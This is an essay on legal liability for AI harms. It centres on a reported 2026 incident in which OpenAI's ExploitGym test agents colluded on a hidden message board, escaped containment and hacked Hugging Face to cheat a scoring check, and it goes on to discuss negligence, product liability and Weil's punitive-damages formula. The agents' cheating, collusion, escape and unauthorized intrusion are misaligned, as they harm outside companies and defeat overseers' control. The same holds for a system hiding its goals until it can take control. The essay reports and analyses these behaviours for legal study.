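Margot Kaminski objects that regulation framed as risk management can neglect individual people. In passages that Kolt quotes, she acknowledges that complex systems make unlikely disasters more likely, and that nobody can measure or predict exactly what those disasters will be. But in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, she argues that risk regulation works best on harms that officials can count. She also argues that it tends to fix a technology so people can keep using it, when sometimes nobody should. It can make a political choice look like a technical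 one, and it usually does nothing to compensate people who are hurt.

If an algorithm rejects a woman's job application, a risk regulator might ask whether the developer tested the algorithm for bias and whether its overall error rate is acceptable. Even if the answer to both is yes, her rejection could still be an error. She wants to know why the algorithm rejected her and to have someone reconsider. Maximin would help her even less, because it ranks two policies with the same worst case equally, no matter how many people like her each one harms.

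Kolt makes almost the opposite complaint about existing proposals. He thinks the EU's AI Act focuses on product safety and harm to individual consumers, and so neglects damage to social and political institutions. Both criticisms can be right, since a law could overlook harm to elections and also give rejected applicants no way to appeal.

Arbel and colleagues partly answer Kaminski by keeping lawsuits alongside licences. They say an injured person shouldn't have to petition the government and hope it acts, and that a lawsuit can alert the public to a dangerous system early. That would help the rejected applicant if she could find out that an algorithm had made the decision.

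## What does existing law do when an AI system causes harm nobody ordered?

Until July 2026, scholars could test their claims about AI and lawsuits only on hypothetical cases. That month, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The harm was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but OpenAI and outside researchers have described the break-in in unusual detail, and lawyers are now arguing over who should be held legally responsible.

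### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in practice targets. OpenAI explains in an August 2026 technical report that it ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its summary of the report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

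An outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI's offices. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found other agents doing the same. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

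The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring software worked. They believed that it would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up this check, but the agents attacked another company in the hope of getting around it. Like GenProg, which deleted its answer file, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

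Between July 11 and 13, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents reached five customer datasets, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

Much of the legal argument concerns what OpenAI knew beforehand. Its report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
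|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents were still using a message board in late June |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test | The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal server | Staff shut the server down, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on July 7 |
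| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | The next day OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in |

METR did not check OpenAI's report, and most of these events fell outside METR's investigation, so the sequence is OpenAI's own account. However, a company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to have volunteered the entry for June 27.

### Who had a guilty mind?

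Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it, even if they acted out of curiosity rather than malice.

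The agents accessed computers without authorization and took information. But an AI system can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the required intent. OpenAI's engineers intended their agents to hack only practice targets. Whoever advised on June 27 that the test could continue was reckless at most. Some CFAA offences require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault about it at all, but the defendant must still have intended the unauthorized access.

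A famous early prosecution shows which kind of intent matters. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the internet and copied itself far more often than he expected, crashing computers around the country. He argued that he had not meant to damage anything. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and losing control of it did not excuse him. OpenAI's staff also lost control of their software, but they had meant to keep it contained.

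The agents' state of mind looks worse than their makers'. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". METR later studied the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined mainly because they expected it to help other agents cheat. METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read these enormous records, and warns that those readers made mistakes.

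If 700 human employees had reasoned this way, a prosecutor could have charged them and probably their employer. American federal courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. With AI agents, there is no guilty employee whose crime a court could attribute to the company.

A prosecutor could try to fill this gap by showing wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 explanation, a wilfully blind person believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. OpenAI's responders did nearly the opposite when they investigated the alarms. A prosecutor might instead try to combine what different employees knew. One team had seen the message board in May, but OpenAI reports that its incident-response leaders did not grasp its significance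 in early July. In a 1987 banking case, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up employees' knowledge, but other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty intention by combining the innocent states of mind of several employees.

Prosecutors have shown little sign of bringing criminal charges. Some legal experts say in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) that a criminal case would face an extremely high burden. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would exclude an accident like OpenAI's, however careless. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and experts are also debating new federal laws and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency,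 but have found no clear-cut answer.

Australian law might offer another way to find the company guilty. A lawsuit against OpenAI also lists Australian government websites among the targets of the company's AI agents. Under Australia's federal criminal code, a court can find that a company intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct. A prosecutor could try to show that OpenAI's culture tolerated AI agents that broke the rules, rather than look for an employee who wanted a break-in. But the code is also written for acts carried out by a company's employee, agent or officer, and its drafters were thinking of human agents.

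### A negligence claim, step by step

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock its cage. His argument is about negligence, but tiger owners are strictly liable for the harm their animals cause, even if they were careful. Whether AI developers should also be strictly liable is a question about how the law should change. For now, a victim would normally have to prove carelessness.

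The fullest guide to this question is *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the research organisation RAND. They conclude that developers already face significant legal risk if they take too little care in developing, storing, testing or deploying advanced AI. They also find much uncertainty, especially about harm caused by a third party who misuses a model, and expect that states may differ on this. A claim over the Hugging Face break-in would not raise the third-party question, because nobody outside OpenAI misused anything.

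Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and money for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that relays Politico's reporting. To win a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

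People ordinarily have to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, but courts are much less willing to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued over the customers they had lost. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not damaged their property.

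Hugging Face's losses look similar, since they are probably mostly staff time, investigators' fees and the cost of rebuilding systems. The company could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers, but courts disagree about whether interfering with data counts as property damage. The biggest obstacle to the claim may therefore be that the harm was mild. Patients harmed by agents shutting down a hospital's ventilators would not face this obstacle.

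The CFAA also lets some victims sue for compensation, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. California recognises a tort of interfering with someone else's computer if the interference harms the computer or stops its owner from using it. That tort requires an intentional act, so Hugging Face would again have to find someone at OpenAI who intended it.

### Was OpenAI careless?

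If Hugging Face could establish a duty of care, it would then have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L. B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

In an example with invented figures, keeping the tests paused for another month after July 5 would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and a break-in would have cost other people $20 million. If the chance of a break-in looked like 10% at the time, the expected harm was $2 million, and OpenAI should have kept the tests paused. If it looked like 2%, the expected harm was $400,000, and OpenAI could reasonably have resumed them. A jury would not do this calculation, but it would have to decide how dangerous the tests looked on July 7, before anyone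 knew the result.

There is evidence on both sides. OpenAI's staff investigated each alarm in the weeks before the break-in, blocked the flaws they found and reported one to the software's maker. The tests also had a good purpose, since OpenAI uses the results to design safeguards. But the staff knew by July 5 that agents had taken over a server, and two days later they restarted tests that encouraged agents to hack.

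Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI writes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This wording matters because negligence is judged by what a reasonable person would have done without hindsight, so a defendant can accept OpenAI's account and still deny negligence. METR can't settle whether OpenAI was negligent, since the quality of the company's safeguards was outside its remit.

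OpenAI has since tightened its controls, but American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness. Otherwise defendants would have a reason to leave a danger in place until the trial was over.

Industry practice is admissible as evidence, but it doesn't decide the case, because a whole industry can be careless. Ramakrishnan and his co-authors advise that developers who fall short of the leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability. They also say that safety advocates can raise the standard of care by publishing better procedures, which plaintiffs can then compare with what a developer did. OpenAI's report may now raise the standard for its competitors, since it sets out new rules on network access, monitoring and independent layers of protection.

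Hugging Face would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts usually require a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. Agents had reached the internet in May and used Hugging Face users' accounts without permission. OpenAI could argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack together. But a break-in at an outside company is a fairly natural thing to fear from agents that are built to hack and have already escaped once.

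Whether Hugging Face could prove causation would depend on which precaution it said OpenAI should have taken. If it argued that OpenAI should have repaired the weakness the agents had used in June, it would probably lose, because OpenAI did block that route and the agents got out by another one that nobody knew about. It would do better to argue that OpenAI should have kept the tests shut down until it had rebuilt the environment, since there would then have been no agents to escape.

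Hugging Face could also say that OpenAI should have left its cyber safeguards on, since METR thinks they would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them, so OpenAI would reply that leaving them on would have made the test useless. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because even with a good reason to turn the safeguards off, OpenAI would have needed stronger containment, as a laboratory does when it grows a dangerous virus.

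OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault because its own systems had weaknesses. In most American states, such a finding would reduce the award but not defeat the claim. If a jury put the loss at $5 million and found Hugging Face 20% responsible, the company would receive $4 million.

The disclosures by other developers raise a simpler question of care. Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and it began to review whether test environments that should have been sealed had given them internet access. Meta attributed a similar incident to a "misconfiguration", and Google made a comparable disclosure. If someone mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, a plaintiff can point to that mistake and needn't argue about whether anyone could have predicted the agents' ingenuity. These disclosures also make it hard for any developer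 to call the next such incident unforeseeable.

### The lawsuits so far

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST seeks an injunction forbidding OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without authorization, including through its agents. LASST was not hacked and does not seek damages.

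Both features follow from the law LASST chose. California's hacking statute lets the owner of an affected computer sue for compensation, but LASST owns no such computer. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff seek an injunction, but not damages, against a business practice that breaks some other law. The plaintiff must have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but required that the spending serve the group's existing mission and not be merely a cost of the lawsuit. If the courts apply that decision broadly, other campaign groups could sue over AI incidents whose victims prefer to keep quiet.

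The complaint also has to address knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the complaint's claim that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* adds the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok. The warnings in June and July give this some support. But OpenAI could have known that agents had misbehaved inside the company without knowing that they would break into Hugging Face.

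AB 316, a California law that took effect in 2026, helps LASST. Under it, a defendant that developed or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Winning the lawsuit might change less than LASST hopes. Part of the order it wants would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without permission, and OpenAI denies that it ever did so knowingly. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That part could cover how OpenAI runs its tests, though a judge may hesitate to supervise a laboratory under such vague terms. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

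State governments can sue without having lost anything themselves. In August, Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that fifteen Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. He says in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, including during testing.

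Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations and endangering state and private computer systems. According to SGGP, relaying NBC News, he also claims that OpenAI tested risky models in an insecure environment, ignored warnings and misled the public about its safety measures. He further alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public.

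No court has ruled on these accusations. The claim about misleading the public may be the easiest to prove, because it concerns what people said and what they knew. Bonta would not need to show that anyone intended or even foresaw the break-in.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, under the state's consumer protection statute and the common law, the body of rules that judges have developed in past cases. In September the state asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, a far broader order than the one LASST wants.

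### Is a model a product?

A person injured by a defective product can sometimes recover damages without proving that the maker was careless. American courts traditionally applied this rule to physical goods such as cars and ladders, and they disagree about whether it covers software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

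Plaintiffs have also made this argument. A complaint published by the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2025) calls OpenAI's GPT-4o model a "defective product". The group has since announced another suit that combines product liability with negligence and unfair competition. Both suits concern harm to people who talked to a chatbot.

If a model is a product, the next question is what counts as a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a missing bolt. A misaligned model usually involves no such departure, because the training worked as the developer planned but produced a goal that nobody wanted. Lawyers would call that a design defect. Many American courts then require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

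A plaintiff who argued that OpenAI should have trained a more honest model would have to show that someone knew how to. That would be harder than proposing a wider base for a ladder, because the alignment problem is unsolved. The plaintiff would have an easier time showing that OpenAI could have added a safeguard around the model, such as a program that blocks dangerous requests. Product liability therefore suits claims about missing safeguards better than claims about misalignment itself.

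The doctrine would help Hugging Face very little in any case, because it applies to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but in a configuration with safeguards off that no customer could buy.

The European Union has answered some of the questions that American courts still dispute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

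| Question | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Courts disagree | Yes, including AI systems |
| Who can claim? | Injured people and, in many cases, companies | Only human beings |
| What losses count? | Injury and damage to other property, but rarely financial loss alone | Death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for work |
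| Who must prove the defect? | The plaintiff, often with an alternative design | The claimant, but a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof too difficult |

The presumption could matter a great deal for AI, because a victim rarely knows how a model works. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and it must take into account a system's ability to keep learning after its release. But Hugging Face would fail almost every requirement for a claim under the directive, because it is a company, the data it lost was mostly professional, and OpenAI had not put the research model on the market. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims whose cases fall outside product liability therefore depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

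### Is an AI agent an employee?

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. If a courier speeds to finish his round and hits a cyclist, his employer pays, even if it had told him to obey the speed limit.

OpenAI's agents resemble the courier. They broke their instructions to get a better score on their assigned task, and the risk came from the work itself. If human testers had done the same, a court would probably find that they had acted within the scope of their jobs, and OpenAI would have to pay for any tort they committed. But the influential summary of agency law that Kolt discusses treats computer programs as tools. If the agents are tools, OpenAI can't be liable for their actions as it would be for an employee's tort, so the plaintiff has to prove that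 OpenAI itself was at fault.

A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing people with software. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis calls this a loophole. He proposes that, for purposes of liability, the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. OpenAI chose the agents' tasks, supplied their computers and used their results, so it would probably count as their employer even though it lost control of them for several days.

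A remaining question is what counts as wrongdoing by a machine. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should stop looking for intentions in AI systems, apply objective standards of conduct, and hold the people and companies who use the systems responsible. A court would then compare the agents with a reasonable person in their position, who would not break into another company to pass a test.

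Together these two proposals would give Hugging Face a much stronger claim, because it would not have to argue about what OpenAI's staff should have noticed. They would not solve its problem with purely financial loss. They also fit a developer that runs its own agents better than one that sells them. If a shop uses an agent built by OpenAI and the agent cheats a supplier, the shop and OpenAI both have some control over the agent and benefit from it. Diamantis's test might make them both employers, and courts would then have to divide the damages between them.

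### Professional duties for engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a profession like medicine. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, would develop technical standards for each field and would police one another. She argues that AI engineers either don't know how to build safer systems or work for companies that tell them not to. She expects little from litigation, since plaintiffs have rarely succeeded against technology companies.

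This would help someone like the on-call responder of June 27. An ordinary employee who wants to stop an expensive test can only offer her opinion against her manager's. A licensed engineer could say that her profession's rules required her to stop it and that she might lose her licence if she didn't. The standards would also help courts. Judges measure a doctor's care against accepted medical practice, but they have mostly refused to recognise a similar malpractice tort for programmers, partly because programming has no agreed standards.

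Medicine, however, had a great deal of settled knowledge to put into its standards, whereas nobody yet knows how to align a highly capable system. A profession can require its members to keep dangerous agents isolated, but it can't yet require a method of aligning them. Responsibility is also harder to assign when hundreds of people contribute to one model than when a surgeon operates on one patient. A licence for building "commercial" products also might not have covered the engineers who trained the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

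## Can liability deter a catastrophe too large to compensate?

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount the company could pay if it lost. OpenAI could afford to compensate Hugging Face for all the harm from the break-in, but no AI developer could compensate the families of a million people killed by its system. A developer that knows this has less reason to prevent those deaths than liability law is meant to give it.

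Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a $10 billion insurance policy, and plans to release a system with a 1 in 500 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. But a court could collect at most $60 billion, so the developer and its insurer together expect to pay 1/500 of that, or $120 million. If six more months of testing would remove the danger and cost $500 million, society would gain a net $1.5 billion from the testing. The developer and insurer would lose a net $380 million, so they have a financial reason to skip the testing.

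Gabriel Weil says in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that he understands insurance policies currently top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Courts tend to award less per death, partly because they don't count what a life was worth to the person who lost it, which Weil also wants to change. His article set the limit on insurable harm at $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that courts should start with a low figure and let developers prove they can insure more.

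Weil calls risks beyond that limit uninsurable, meaning that the harm would be so large that nobody could in practice enforce a compensatory award. It might bankrupt the developer, stop the courts from working, or leave nobody alive to sue. Letting victims sue every company involved would help only a little. In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), his summary of the article, Weil estimates that this would raise the limit by less than a factor of ten.

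### Weil's remedy

Weil combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

He wants strict liability partly because negligence rarely covers the decision to build a system at all. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he adds that negligence only pushes developers to adopt existing safety practices, whereas strict liability also rewards them for finding better ones, which matters because alignment is still unsolved.

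But strict liability doesn't help with the judgment-proof problem. If the developer in the example had been careless, it would owe $1 trillion under either rule and could pay at most $60 billion.

The insurance requirement would rise with a system's potentially dangerous capabilities. Before training, a developer would need cover based on the capabilities it expected, and before release, cover based on the capabilities that tests had found. It could proceed only if an insurer agreed to sell it a policy it could afford, or if investors gave it enough spare capital to self-insure. Weil accepts that this is partly ex ante regulation. The requirement is meant to give a veto to someone more cautious than the developer's own executives, who may underrate the danger.

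Punitive damages are the most original and most disputed part of Weil's plan. Since no court can collect after a catastrophe, Weil wants developers to pay for that risk earlier, in "near-miss" cases, where a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

His main example is a clinical trial in which an AI system manipulates people into taking a dangerous drug. Suppose that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

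### The formula

Not every injury says equally much about the danger of catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), a forum post by Weil, gives a formula for dividing the total among plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $150 million |
| N | Expected harm from the uninsurable risks that the developer created | $1 billion |
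| CP | The plaintiff's compensatory damages | $2 million |
| CT | Total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct | $20 million |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury | 0.9 |
| EA | Average elasticity across all the compensable harms | 0.6 |

Elasticity (EP) here measures how much precautions against one harm also reduce another. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

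A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, with each life valued at $10 million, gives an N of $1 billion. The plaintiff in the table suffered a tenth of the compensable harm, so her basic share of N is $100 million. Her injury is also 1.5 times as closely tied to the catastrophe as the average injury, which raises her award to $150 million.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it could be to agree on an elasticity. OpenAI might have prevented it by disconnecting the test computers from the internet or by training agents that didn't try to cheat. Training better-behaved agents would probably reduce the risk of catastrophe more. Weil's summary ties the award to the most cost-effective precautions, so OpenAI could argue for a low elasticity by showing that disconnecting the computers was the cheapest fix.

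When the risk is extinction, even a near-miss award can be too large to collect. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all of the about 8 billion people alive would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. That is eight times the largest insurance policies Weil describes, and more than the developer in the first example could pay.

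### Do the awards add up?

The formula is meant to make a developer expect to pay about N in punitive damages. Whether it does so depends on two definitions.

Weil's post defines EA only as the average elasticity. If that means a simple average, the awards may not add up to N. Suppose N is $1 billion, and one plaintiff suffers $18 million of harm with an elasticity of 0.2 while another suffers $2 million with an elasticity of 1. The simple average is 0.6, so the plaintiffs receive $300 million and $167 million, which is less than half of N in total. If the elasticities were swapped, the awards would total about $1.53 billion.

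The awards add up to N if the average is weighted by each plaintiff's damages. In the first case the weighted average is 0.28 (nine-tenths of 0.2 plus one-tenth of 1). The plaintiffs then receive about $643 million and $357 million, or $1 billion in all. A statute could easily fix the problem by specifying the weighted average.

The definition of CT matters more. The post first defines CT as expected harm, but it later describes estimating it as a matter of how much compensable harm the system "has actually done". These are different amounts whenever a near miss was uncertain beforehand. Suppose N is $1 billion and there was a 50% chance of a near miss that injured people to the extent of $20 million:

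| How the court measures CT | CT | Punitive damages after a near miss | What the developer expected to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm expected beforehand | $10 million | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm that occurred | $20 million | $1 billion | $500 million |

If the court bases its calculation on the harm that occurred, the developer expects to pay only half of N, because half the time there is no near miss and no lawsuit. The clinical trial example has the same flaw if its injuries were uncertain, since it divides exactly $2 billion among the people who were hurt.

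The choice also affects what developers would try to prevent. Weil writes that a measure that reduces compensable harm but not the uninsurable risk would leave a developer's expected punitive damages unchanged, unless it eliminated compensable harm. That is true only if CT is the expected harm. If courts instead used the harm that occurred, a developer could cut its expected punitive damages from $500 million to $50 million by making near misses ten times rarer, without making a catastrophe any less likely.

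Expected harm is therefore the better measure, but it makes awards grow as near misses become rarer. At a 5% chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $20 billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 trillion, and the developer would be as judgment-proof after a near miss as after the catastrophe. Weil's remedy works best when near misses are fairly common and the expected harm from catastrophe is modest compared with the developer's wealth.

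### What would the courts allow?

American law has two obstacles to such awards. One is that courts usually require malice or recklessness, which would rule out awards for most AI accidents. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil's full article, argues that punitive damages must be available without either. He thinks state courts have the power to drop the requirement but couldn't easily do so for AI alone, so he considers legislation more likely.

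The other obstacle is constitutional, so a statute can't remove it. The Supreme Court has held that extreme punitive awards violate the Due Process Clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, according to FindLaw's summary, it rejected $145 million in punitive damages where the plaintiffs' compensatory damages were $1 million. A Federalist Society article quotes the Court's observation that few awards much above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages will satisfy due process, though the Court declined to set a fixed limit.

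The trial participants in Weil's example would receive 200 times their compensatory damages. If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensatory damages, they could collect $90 million in punitive damages between them, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk. Colby (2008), in the *Yale Law Journal*, discusses a further restriction from *Philip Morris v. Williams*, which held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. A developer would argue that a near-miss award is even odder, because it makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders that never happened.

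Weil replies that some precedents do support high ratios, and that his awards serve an accepted purpose of punitive damages by deterring conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. Calandrillo (2012) supports this view in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, where he criticises the Court's ten-to-one presumption as arbitrary and says the justices need a lesson in law and economics.

In his summary, Weil also says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised. He may be conceding too much. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, and the lead opinion considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But that scheme was a deliberate fraud, and the harm it threatened was far easier to estimate than human extinction.

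### Can a jury put a price on the risk?

Weil suggests that juries use tests of the system to help estimate N. Experts would list the routes by which it might cause a catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would take it. If those chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and the harm would be $1 trillion, that route would add $100 million to N. The total would be a minimum, because the list would leave out routes nobody had thought of.

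The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system. It couldn't infer that the risk was high merely because an accident happened, or zero because no catastrophe followed, but it could treat the accident as evidence of what the developer should have noticed.

N is hard to set because experts disagree enormously about the chance of extinction. An estimate of 1 in a billion would make N $80 million, while an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would make it $8 trillion. Lohn (2026), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says there is little empirical evidence on which to base an estimate.

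The first of Weil's two answers is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and regulators have to make theirs before anything has gone wrong. This is true, but a jury has to choose a dollar figure, while a regulator can require a sensible test without deciding whether the risk is worth $80 million or $8 trillion.

He also answered, on AXRP, that juries needn't be accurate. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so random errors cancel out as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. This holds only if developers can pay the awards. Suppose the right award is $50 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $90 billion. The average is correct, but a developer with $60 billion would pay either $10 billion or $60 billion, so it expects to pay $35 billion.

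In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, doubts that such awards would make developers more careful. Trout argues that courts' estimates would vary widely and miss much of the available information. A developer facing a large and unpredictable award might decide that "powerful legal teams" are a safer investment than accident prevention. Many large companies would probably invest in both.

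### No warning, or a hidden one

A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would produce no near miss. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his remedy won't work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give a warning. He doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect such cases, but the argument from instrumental convergence is one, since a capable system would have a reason to hide its goals until it could act on them. The remedy may therefore be weakest against the most dangerous systems.

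Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. Weil expects it to restrain developers who wrongly believe that near misses are rare. But if near misses really are rare, the insurer will rarely have to pay either, and it has no reason to charge for a catastrophe after which nobody can sue. Several states, including California and New York, also generally forbid insurance against punitive damages because they want the wrongdoer to bear the punishment. Unless those rules changed, an insurer in those states would have no stake in N.

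Developers might also eliminate the near misses that warn of a catastrophe while doing little to prevent the catastrophe itself. When one reader of Weil's summary worried that the plan would discourage only small incidents, Weil agreed that there was a "potential Goodhart problem". His solution is to weight the elasticities heavily, so that the largest awards go to cases where any cheap way to prevent the plaintiff's injury also makes catastrophe less likely.

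This helps with accidents that a developer prevents only superficially, but not with accidents that it conceals. OpenAI published its own account of the warnings in May and June. If each warning had been evidence for a billion-dollar claim, the company's lawyers would have had strong reasons to advise against publishing it. California already alleges that OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents, and Weil's awards would make silence more profitable. But they would also give victims a much better reason to sue. Hugging Face's lack of time and money for a legal fight would matter less if a lawyer expected a share of $150 million.

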